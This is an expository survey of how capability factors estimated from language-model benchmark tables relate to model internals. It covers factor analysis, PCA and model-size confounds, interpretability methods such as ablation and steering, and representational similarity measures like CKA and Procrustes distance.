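# Representational similarity across language models as a link between capability factors and model internals

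## Two ways to describe what a model can do

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to measure what a model can do, and they try to explain the scores in two ways. Some borrow from psychometrics, the theory of mental testing. They collect the benchmark scores of many models and estimate a few hidden quantities that would account for how the scores rise and fall together. Others work in interpretability. They examine the inside of one model at a time and look for the parts that perform a particular function.

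Researchers who study capability factors and those who study model internals both use words like "reasoning" for what they find, but they may not have found the same thing. That depends largely on how similar different models are internally. A quantity that researchers estimate across dozens of models can match something inside those models only if the models share it.

### A factor in a table of scores

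*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of the psychometric approach. Burnell and colleagues arranged the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, in a score matrix with one row per model and one column per task. The models had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with a mean correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Burnell and colleagues then used factor analysis, which re-expresses many correlated columns through a few unobserved variables. They settled on three of these capability factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

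A benchmark's loading on a factor is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and a model's factor score is an estimate of how much of the factor the model has. Grade-school maths problems (the benchmark GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH) and two synthetic pattern-matching tasks all load heavily on the reasoning factor. A high reasoning score therefore means, roughly, that a model did better on these benchmarks than the other models in the table.

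Factor analysis works on differences between models, so it would not detect an ability that all 29 models had to the same degree, however important that ability was. Analysts name a factor after estimating it, by looking at which benchmarks load on it and choosing a word that fits. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) estimated eight factors from a table of 60 models and 44 tasks, and used two language models to help name them, which produced labels such as "Grad-level reasoning". The paper calls its factors skills, but uses the word to mean only a dimension of model behaviour.

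### Components inside one model

The interpretability example needs a little anatomy. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe a layer as two blocks. The attention block consists of several heads, each of which brings information from other token positions to the current one. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector $x^l$ that arrives at layer $l$. Each adds its output to it:

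$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and position. Later layers work from the sum, so changing an activation in one layer affects the layers after it. Most of the experiments below use this effect.

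Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a simple kind of reasoning inside a single model, Meta's Llama3-70B. Each prompt contains two complete three-word sequences and a third missing its last word, which the model has to supply. All three sequences in a prompt follow the same pattern, either ABA ("lamp river lamp") or ABB ("lamp river river"). The words are chosen at random, so associations between particular words don't help. Llama3-70B completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

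They found three groups of attention heads that work one after another. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words within a sequence and output each word's role, A or B, largely in place of the word itself. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" predict the next role in the pattern. In late layers, "retrieval heads" copy the word that has that role in the unfinished sequence.

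Yang and colleagues tested this with patching. The sequences "lamp river lamp" (ABA) and "river lamp lamp" (ABB) end in the same word, but that word is an A in the first and a B in the second. They ran the model on prompts of both kinds and copied the output of a single head from one run into the other. If the model's answer shifted towards what the other rule requires, the head must have carried the word's role, because the word itself had not changed.

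They also removed the highest-scoring heads one by one, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads before the probability fell to zero. These results come from 20 prompts, and the heads' outputs kept some trace of the actual words, so "role" is a slight idealisation. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) supports the basic finding. It uses a different method to decide which heads a task needs, and found that heads identified by patching matter more for ABA and ABB problems than the remaining heads.

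These findings all come from one network, Llama3-70B. The table that Burnell and colleagues analysed covers 29 other models, all older. One of the tasks that load on their reasoning factor is pattern matching over abstract symbols. Attention heads of the kind Yang and colleagues found might perform this matching in those models too, but neither study tested that.

### Reading and changing activations

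To compare two models inside, researchers need an object that both models have. They feed the same n inputs to each model, keep one activation per input from a chosen layer, and stack these as the rows of a matrix with n rows and d columns, where d is the length of the vector. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call this matrix the representation of the model at that layer. (A language model produces an activation at every token, so someone has to pick a position, often the last, or take an average.)

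Matching rows of two such matrices belong to the same input, but the columns don't correspond. Two models often differ in the number of columns, d, and even when d is the same, the column order is arbitrary. Comparisons therefore tend to measure whether the same inputs are close together in both models, as the widely used score CKA does.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences, then fitted linear probes to the activations at the last position. They fitted the probes on prompts with one rule and tested them on prompts with the other. In early layers the probes generalized by role, meaning that they still distinguished A from B under the other rule. In later layers they generalized by which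 word was the correct answer, so the model had converted information about roles into information about the answer between those layers. Probes can locate such information, but they can't show that the model uses it.

Ablation comes closer to showing what a model uses. The researcher removes a component, or a direction in the activations, and observes how the output changes. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to attention heads that copy text, replacing each head's output with its average over 1,024 random documents so that it no longer depends on the prompt. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the heads that copy token by token destroyed the copying of nonsense strings but did not impair translation or synonym tasks. Ablating a different group of heads, which copy whole words by meaning, did the reverse. With 32 of the token-copying heads ablated,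 the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. The two groups' effects were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9b.

A steering vector works by addition. The researcher adds a direction to the activations and checks whether the output changes in the intended way. Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA prompts, which gave a vector $e_A$, and over many ABB prompts, which gave $e_B$. For a new ABA prompt they replaced the activation $z$ at that word with

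$$z - e_A + e_B$$

in every layer at once, and counted how often the model switched to the answer that ABB would require. They call this share the flip rate. In models that had seen at least 100,000 different training examples it was 100%. They also trained models on data in which every word appeared only as an A or only as a B. These models had near-perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, yet their flip rate was close to zero. A network can get the score without the mechanism.

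### Two conceptions of capability

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argue that AI researchers treat capabilities too informally, and they propose several remedies. One is to state the range of inputs on which a model computes a given function. Two others correspond to the examples above.

Under the internal computations conception, a capability is a function that some part of the network implements. A model can add if it contains a circuit (a subset of its components and connections) that adds, even when that circuit is inactive. This conception is useful for safety because a model that never displays a dangerous ability may still contain a circuit for it, and further training could bring out that ability. It is difficult to apply in practice because circuits are hard to find in large models.

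The latent factors conception defines capabilities as the variables that explain how scores vary across a population of models. Anwar and colleagues compare this conception to psychology and the internal conception to neuroscience. Both conceptions treat behaviour as the joint product of several capabilities, but the latent factors conception does not try to ground them in anything the network computes. Anwar and colleagues caution that a factor may have no natural interpretation as a capability, and that people who interpret it as one anyway may form false beliefs about the model.

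The reasoning factor shows how this could happen. In one of the two versions of Burnell and colleagues' analysis, the benchmarks that load most strongly on it are TruthfulQA, a question-answering test that they count as a test of bias, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Every maths benchmark loads less strongly, and two tests of deductive reasoning load only weakly. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the bias tests require a model to work out an answer where stored knowledge would mislead it. That may be right, but scores on the factor also correlate (r = 0.44) with whether developers had tuned the model to follow instructions, and an analyst who started from that fact might have chosen a different name.

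Anwar and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can define exactly what it means for a model to use "the same capability" in two tasks. To connect the two conceptions, researchers need to answer a harder version of this question that involves two models as well as two tasks.

### The argument for a link

Someone who wants to match capability factors to model internals, by way of what models have in common, has to defend five premises.

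1. Capability factors stand for properties of the models. A factor score has to reflect something about the model itself, over and above the choice of benchmarks and of the other models in the table. It should also be the right sort of property: Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that extracted factors often turn out to be proxies for model size. The premise would fail if the factors dissolved, or changed their meaning, once analysts accounted for size or swapped in other benchmarks and models.

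2. Different models represent inputs alike. Given the same n inputs, two models have to arrange them in a similar way, with the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. Evidence that the resemblance between separately trained models is no greater than chance, on a measure free of known biases, would refute this.

3. The computation that follows can use what is alike. Two representations might agree in their broad layout and still differ in exactly the details on which later layers depend. If one model's later layers could do nothing with another model's activations, even after a simple translation between the two sets of columns, the premise would be false.

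4. What is alike divides into skills that researchers can recognise as the same in two models. An internal skill here means a part or direction inside a model that does an identifiable piece of work in several tasks, and only an intervention such as ablation can establish one, since a correlation is not enough. Recognising it elsewhere takes a criterion, and the criterion has to settle awkward cases. The small models that Li and Webb trained contain symbol abstraction heads, as Llama3-70B does, but then apply the rule by rotating activations, without the other two groups of heads. The premise would be wrong if models that solve the same tasks did so with parts that no principled criterion could pair up.

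5. Differences in the strength of those skills account for the factor scores. Ablation within one model does not settle this. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) describes a procedure that ablates the parameters tied to an ability and records how far accuracy falls on each benchmark, which gives a measure of how much the benchmark depends on the ability in that model. It leaves open whether models with higher scores have more of the ability. What would refute the premise is a set of models with very different factor scores and equally strong skills.

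The premises are in slight tension, because shared representations and skills require models to be alike, while factors exist only where models differ. Both can hold only if models have the same kinds of skill in different amounts. A skill that every model has in full would contribute nothing to any factor, even though it could be the easiest to find with interpretability methods.

One can also keep the factors and reject the attempt to link them to model internals. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares several philosophical accounts of what makes a test valid. The causal account, which Freiesleben credits to the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the thing a test measures exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. This is close to combining the first and last premises. Freiesleben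 thinks the requirement is too strict for language models at present, because interpretability researchers have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. He prefers a "nomological" account, in which a term like reasoning gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other abilities and tests. On this account, a reasoning factor could be legitimate even if it had no counterpart inside any model.

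A defender of the link can reply that a factor without an internal counterpart gives little guidance about a model unlike those in the table. But behaviour alone cannot establish that such a counterpart exists. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations, so even a perfect match in benchmark scores would not settle the second premise.

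## What a capability factor is

The first premise is that a factor score reflects something about the model itself. Factor analysis does not guarantee this, because it leaves more undecided than factor names like "reasoning" suggest.

### The factor model

Suppose the scores on every benchmark have mean 0 and variance 1 across the models in the table. For model $i$ and benchmark $j$, factor analysis assumes

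$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{j1} f_{i1} + \dots + \lambda_{jk} f_{ik} + e_{ij}$$

The score $x_{ij}$ is the sum of the model's factor scores $f$, each multiplied by the benchmark's loading $\lambda$ on that factor, plus noise $e$. The noise covers anything specific to one benchmark, such as odd prompt wording or errors in the answer key. There are fewer factors ($k$) than benchmarks. The analyst observes only the scores on the left and has to estimate everything on the right.

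Maimon and colleagues use the standard assumptions: the factors have variance 1 and don't correlate with each other, and the noise terms are independent of the factors and of one another. The correlation between two different benchmarks $j$ and $m$ is then

$$r_{jm} = \lambda_{j1}\lambda_{m1} + \dots + \lambda_{jk}\lambda_{mk}$$

In a factor model, benchmarks correlate only because they load on the same factors. If two benchmarks both load 0.8 on one factor and 0 on the rest, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The factor also accounts for 64% of each benchmark's variance, and the remaining 36% is specific to that benchmark. In practice, the analyst starts from the observed correlations and searches for loadings that reproduce them.

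The factor scores are estimates too. With only those two benchmarks, the best estimate of a model's factor score is 0.49 times the sum of its two results, and this estimate shares 78% of its variance with the factor.

### Two readings of the same scores

Take four benchmarks, two of maths and two of reading. Here are two sets of loadings for them on two factors:

| Benchmark | Solution A | Solution B |
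|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Maths 2 | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Reading 1 | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, −0.57) |
| Reading 2 | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, −0.57) |

Solution A looks like two separate skills, maths and reading. Solution B looks like a general ability that helps equally with everything, plus a contrast between models that lean towards maths and models that lean towards reading.

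Both solutions imply exactly the same correlations. The two maths benchmarks correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in solution A and at 0.57 × 0.57 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.64 in solution B, where 0.57 is 0.8 divided by √2, rounded. A maths and a reading benchmark correlate at 0 in both solutions, since the two products in solution B cancel.

The factor scores change to match. A model that is good at maths and average at reading has scores (1, 0) in solution A and (0.71, 0.71) in solution B. Both solutions predict results of 0.8 on the maths benchmarks and 0 on the reading ones.

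This works for any table. Write the loadings as a matrix $\Lambda$ and let $Q$ be any rotation of the factor axes. Since $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix,

$$(\Lambda Q)(\Lambda Q)^\top = \Lambda QQ^\top \Lambda^\top = \Lambda\Lambda^\top$$

and the implied correlations stay the same. Collecting more models doesn't help, because the ambiguity would remain even if the analyst knew the correlations perfectly.

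Analysts therefore pick a rotation by convention. Varimax, a popular choice, produces loadings that tend to be either large or close to zero, so it would favour solution A in the example. Burnell and colleagues used oblimin, which also allows factors to correlate, and report that an uncorrelated rotation gave very similar results. These conventions make factors easier to interpret, but they are not evidence about what models contain. Interpretability researchers could cite the same scores to justify looking for either a maths skill or a general ability.

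### Principal components

Many studies use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Kearns shows that this amounts to a factor model with zero noise, so the components also include variation specific to single benchmarks. In the maths and reading example, the two factors account for 64% of the variance, and the first two principal components for 82%.

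Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose method Kearns describes, applied PCA to the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. Three components explained 96.7% of the variance, and the first alone explained about 80%. They wanted to forecast how well stronger models would do on other tasks, and their forecasts were more accurate than those based on training compute or parameter count. For forecasting, it matters little whether a component corresponds to an ability.

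In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) interprets the first component psychologically, naming it G after *g*, the general factor in human intelligence testing. Across 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, G explains 90% of the variance and weights all five benchmarks almost equally. The second component explains 7% and weights GSM8K and HumanEval (a coding test) in the opposite direction from MATH and GPQA (a graduate-level science test).

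This is solution B again, a general ability plus a contrast. PCA always produces this pattern when all the benchmarks correlate positively: the first component then has weights of one sign, and every later component has to mix signs. The 90% adds little either. With $K$ benchmarks and an average correlation of $\bar r$, the first component explains roughly

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,\bar r}{K}$$

of the variance, so the figure mostly restates how strongly the benchmarks correlate.

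Krakauer also subtracts G from the scores and examines the residuals. Seven of the ten residual correlations are negative, with a mean of −0.24, which he takes as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction alone would produce this negative average. G weights the benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five residuals must add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The residual correlation of +0.59 between MATH and GPQA is harder to explain this way, though it comes from only 19 models.

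Maimon and colleagues ran both PCA and factor analysis on their table of benchmark scores. Models' rankings on each component correlated with their rankings on the corresponding factor at only 0.49 to 0.73. They prefer factors, partly because factor scores correlate more strongly with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The average of a model's eight factor scores correlates with its Arena rating at 0.73, against 0.28 for the PCA version. That test covers 13 models, and the plain average of the benchmark scores correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86. They attribute this to a few benchmarks that happen to match what Arena voters reward.

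### How many factors

The analyst also has to choose the number of factors. Under Kaiser's rule, a common choice, the analyst keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single benchmark has. In parallel analysis, which is stricter, the analyst shuffles each column of the table many times to destroy the real correlations, then keeps only factors larger than those found in the shuffled tables. On a six-benchmark version of Krakauer's data, a second component passes Kaiser's rule but fails parallel analysis.

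Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance explained, and found eight factors. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies parallel analysis to 156 models on ten prominent benchmarks and keeps a single factor, on which every benchmark loads above 0.76. By that analysis, one number per model captures most of how the models differ on these ten benchmarks.

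Researchers can also start from a theory. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac (2024) assigned benchmarks in advance to abilities that psychologists distinguish in humans, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. None of the factor models built this way fit acceptably. The factor model that did fit had a general factor underlying every benchmark and a second factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

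| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | factor analysis | three factors (33%, 31% and 17% of variance) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | PCA | three components, the first about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | factor analysis | general factor (66%) plus one other |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | factor analysis | eight factors |
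| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | factor analysis | five factors, the first 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | factor analysis | one factor (75%) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | one component (90%) |

Some of this disagreement comes from the benchmarks. A table of ten difficult academic tests can't reveal a factor for summarising documents, because none of the tests involves summarising. The percentages also can't be compared across rows, because PCA counts benchmark-specific variance as explained, while Kearns's figure leaves it out of the total.

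### Changing the table

Maimon and colleagues tested how stable their factors were. In each of five trials, they removed a random 30% of the models, and all eight factors reappeared within 14 degrees of their original directions. Removing a single benchmark moved the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. But refitting with six or seven factors produced shifts of 43 to 60 degrees, and some factors merged or disappeared.

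These checks each use a single table, and a harder test is whether a factor reappears in someone else's. The benchmarks that load most heavily on Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor are spread across several factors in Maimon and colleagues' analysis. BBQ is grouped with tests of whether one sentence follows from another, TruthfulQA with instruction following, and CivilComments, a test of recognising toxic comments, with ethical judgement. MATH shares a factor with faithful summarisation, and GSM8K is split between that factor and expert question answering. Only synthetic pattern matching loads noticeably on the factor that Maimon and colleagues call "Grad-level reasoning", and only at 0.42.

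Moving maths next to summarisation is hard to describe as a finer division of reasoning, although eight factors will divide the tasks more finely than three, and the two teams scored some tasks differently. Burnell and colleagues' solution also fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.70, where the usual minimum is 0.90. Its approximation error was 0.26, where the usual maximum is 0.10. They expected poor values with only 29 models, and added a Bayesian analysis because Bayesian methods work better with small samples.

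The positive correlation between benchmarks does recur across studies. The average correlation is 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' data, 0.64 in Kearns's, 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's, and 0.82 in Krakauer's.

### Model size

Kearns argues that model size plays the same role in tables of benchmark scores as age does in children's test scores. If children aged five to fifteen took reading and arithmetic tests, their scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at both. A factor analysis that ignored age would find a large general factor that mostly reflected their ages.

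Burnell and colleagues' figures show how this could work. The logarithm of model size correlates at 0.70 with their comprehension factor, at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.49 with language modelling. If size were the only link between reasoning and language modelling, the two factors would correlate at 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.25. The observed correlation is 0.22. Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, somewhat more than the 0.36 and 0.34 that size alone would predict. All of these correlations are imprecise because the sample has only 29 models.

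Kearns had much more data, with scores for 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran until March 2025. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. Parameter count explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on this factor.

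His repair, the structured capabilities model, lets size act on the factors:

$$f_i = w \log n_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of parameters in model $i$, $w$ sets how strongly each factor grows with size, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of model $i$'s ability that size does not explain. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test starts at the level of guessing and can't exceed 100%, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. Kearns also transforms the scores, which straightens that curve.

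With both changes the dominant factor disappears, and three factors of more comparable size replace it. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion that came from ignoring size. But he also fitted the transformed scores without the size term, which makes it possible to see what each change does:

| Transformed scores | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance of the three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |
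| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| Approximation error (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Bayesian information criterion (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The dominant factor splits in both columns, so the transformation caused the split. Adding size slightly worsens two of the measures of fit but improves the third, the Bayesian criterion, which is better when a model explains the data with few parameters.

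Kearns's results therefore support a weaker claim than his conclusion. Model size explains about half of the dominant factor. When he removed the effect of size from each subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Some of the remainder could reflect scale in a broader sense, because parameter count doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on.

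One of the three new factors loads on counting and simple parsing, another on sarcasm and causal judgement, and the last on tasks with many steps to keep track of. Each starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before. Kearns interprets the factors as three capabilities, but they could equally be, at least in part, groups of easy, medium and hard tasks.

He also tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time. He estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, used the lower 80% of scores on the hidden subtask to learn how they related to those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for PCA and 3.56 for parameter count alone. The advantage over PCA is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask. The gap between either method and parameter count is more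 informative, because a factor that only reflected size should not predict so much better than size does.

There is also evidence against a single dimension. In Burnell and colleagues' data, instruction tuning correlates with higher reasoning scores but with lower language modelling scores (r = −0.50). Model size can't account for these opposite relationships.

Release date can mislead in the same way as size. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line trend over time explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark, and removing the trend lowers the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. He also reports that G weakened, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to developers adopting different designs. Saturation could have the same effect, because when most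 models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and noisy, and correlations fall. His figure for the newest models, 64%, comes from four models and four benchmarks, too few for any test.

How size produces the correlations matters for the first premise. If larger models score higher because they have more of some ability, a factor can track size and still measure that ability, and removing the effect of size would discard the differences that need explaining. Kearns's model allows for this, since size affects scores through the capabilities. The size objection does undermine the inference from one dominant factor to one ability, because ten unrelated abilities that all improve with size would produce the same dominant factor. The objection is hard to check for commercial models because, as Maimon and colleagues note, developers rarely disclose their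 size.

### Holding the base model fixed

Another way to control for size is to compare only models of the same size. Developers often start from a base model, the product of initial training, and fine-tune it on additional data. All the fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, for example, have the same size and initial training, so neither can explain why their scores differ.

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to Open LLM Leaderboard scores for more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. The paper assumes that the same few capabilities underlie the scores for every base model, and that some capabilities influence others among models derived from the same base model. The strength of that influence may differ between base models.

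These assumptions reduce the rotation problem. For each base model, Jin and colleagues look for sources of variation that are fully independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If the sources don't follow a bell curve, generally only one rotation makes them independent. They then look for a single set of capabilities that fits all the base models at once. The capabilities still aren't fully determined, because a later capability in the chain can include some of the earlier ones without changing the fit.

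Jin and colleagues used four base models, two from Llama and two from Qwen, and found three capabilities. General reasoning influences instruction following, which in turn influences advanced maths. To test the second link, they fine-tuned three of the base models on roughly 500 instruction-following examples, which also raised the models' maths scores. They suggest that some gains on maths benchmarks after fine-tuning may therefore reflect better compliance with instructions rather than better mathematics.

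They then repeated the analysis with two smaller base models added. The instruction-following and maths factors changed little, but the most general factor, general reasoning, became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. The design is also least informative about this factor, because Jin and colleagues find that initial training mostly determines it, and holding the base model fixed removes differences in initial training.

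*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also groups models by family, and counts a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families. It reports four skills, each corresponding to one benchmark, and two of them are again maths and instruction following. This gives some support for treating those two as distinct, though both analyses use the same leaderboard.

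### Correlation without a common cause

Even a factor that survived all of this, with the same loadings in every table and at every model size, might not correspond to any single thing. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916, and Krakauer mentions his account among the challenges to *g*. If each test draws on a random half of a large pool of small, unrelated elements of ability, any two tests share about a quarter of the pool, which is half of what each one uses, so they correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis would then find one general factor on which every test loads at about 0.71, even though nothing in the pool is general. In a language model, the elements might be thousands of facts, formats and small procedures. A high factor score would mean that the model had many of them, and no single component would correspond to the factor.

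## How similarity between representations is measured

Researchers test the second premise, that different models represent inputs alike, by computing a similarity score for a pair of representations. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers more than thirty ways to compute such a score, and the same pair of models can come out as similar under one and dissimilar under another.

### What a score should ignore

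The order of a representation's columns is arbitrary because swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights the next layer applies to them, leaves the network's output unchanged.

Many other changes cancel in the same way. In a network with two layers and no nonlinearities, a matrix $W_1$ turns an input $x$ into hidden activations, and a second matrix $W_2$ turns those into the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

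$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x$$

The hidden activations change from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$, which may be a rotated, stretched or skewed version of the originals, but the output stays the same. In nonlinear networks, fewer such changes preserve the output. If a layer uses ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, one can still reorder the units, or double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, without changing the output. Rotating the layer would generally change it.

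A similarity measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to either representation leaves the score unchanged. Some measures are invariant only to reordering the columns, and others to any rotation or reflection, which includes reordering. The most permissive are invariant to every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions and shrink others. Most measures are also invariant to uniform rescaling and to adding the same vector to every input's representation.

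Researchers disagree about which differences between representations a measure should ignore. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues (2017) wanted to ignore all invertible linear maps, because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo any of them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected that these maps affect training. They added that if a representation has more columns than there are inputs, a linear map can turn almost any representation into any other, so a measure that ignores such maps would find nearly all of them identical. This can easily happen with language models, where it is not unusual to compare layers with 4,096 columns on a test set of 1,000 inputs.

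### Five measures

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the representations of the same $n$ inputs in two models, with one row per input. Analysts usually centre them first by subtracting each column's mean.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and avoids matching columns altogether. The analyst computes the distance $\delta$ between every pair of inputs, separately in each model, and correlates the two lists of distances:

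$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{corr}_{i<j}\big(\text{rank}\,\delta(x_i,x_j),\ \text{rank}\,\delta(y_i,y_j)\big)$$

Because the correlation uses ranks, RSA depends on which pairs are further apart than which others, and ignores by how much.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one representation has no directions left. The score is usually the average of these correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change the score, so CCA has the problem that Kornblith and colleagues described. One variant, SVCCA, first drops the directions with little variance, and another, PWCCA, gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations.

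Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed instead. Its linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent formula uses the two $n \times n$ tables of dot products between inputs, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

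CKA is high when pairs of inputs with a large dot product in one model also have a large dot product in the other. It doesn't change when a representation is rotated or rescaled uniformly, but it does when the representation is stretched along only some directions.

For example, two models might represent four inputs with one column each, $X = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $Y = (2, 1, -1, -2)$, both of which have mean zero. The products of their entries add up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, so the numerator is $6^2 = 36$. The squares of $X$ add up to 4 and those of $Y$ to 10, so the denominator is $4 \times 10 = 40$ and CKA is 36/40 = 0.9. Both models separate inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, but only the second has different values within each pair. If the second model had $Y = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ instead, the products would cancel and CKA would be 0.

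Procrustes distance takes the instruction to ignore rotations literally. The analyst scales both representations so that their squared entries add up to 1, rotates or reflects one to lie as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left:

$$d^2(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\,\|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\sum_i s_i$$

Here $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and the $s_i$ are the singular values of $X^\top Y$. Each $s_i$ measures how strongly the two representations vary together along one pair of matched directions. The distance $d^2$ is 0 when the representations match perfectly and 2 when they do not vary together along any direction.

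Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at each input's immediate surroundings. For input $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to it in the first model and $N_Y(i)$ the $k$ closest in the second. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{mKNN}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

It ignores everything that leaves these sets unchanged, including the actual distances and the arrangement of inputs that are far apart.

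| Measure | $Y = (2, 1, -1, -2)$ | $Y = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, with ordinary distance | 0.85 | −0.50 |
| CCA | 0.95 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.90 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance $d^2$ (0 is a perfect match) | 0.10 | 2 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 1$ | 1 | 0 |

The measures broadly agree here, but they can disagree widely even on representations with only two columns. Suppose two uncorrelated signals $a$ and $b$, such as the length of a text and its sentiment, vary equally across the inputs. One model has the columns $(10a,\, b)$ and the other has $(a,\, 10b)$. Both contain the same information, so CCA is 1, its maximum. But CKA is 0.02, and the Procrustes distance is 1.6 out of 2.

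The difference comes from how much weight the measures give to variance. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) writes CCA and CKA in the same terms and finds that CKA also weights each direction by its variance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) compares CKA with Procrustes distance, which depends on the singular values $s_i$. CKA depends on their squares, so it gives more weight to the strongest directions. A CKA close to 1 guarantees a good Procrustes match. But one representation can predict another perfectly through a linear map even when their CKA is close to zero, as in the example with length and sentiment.

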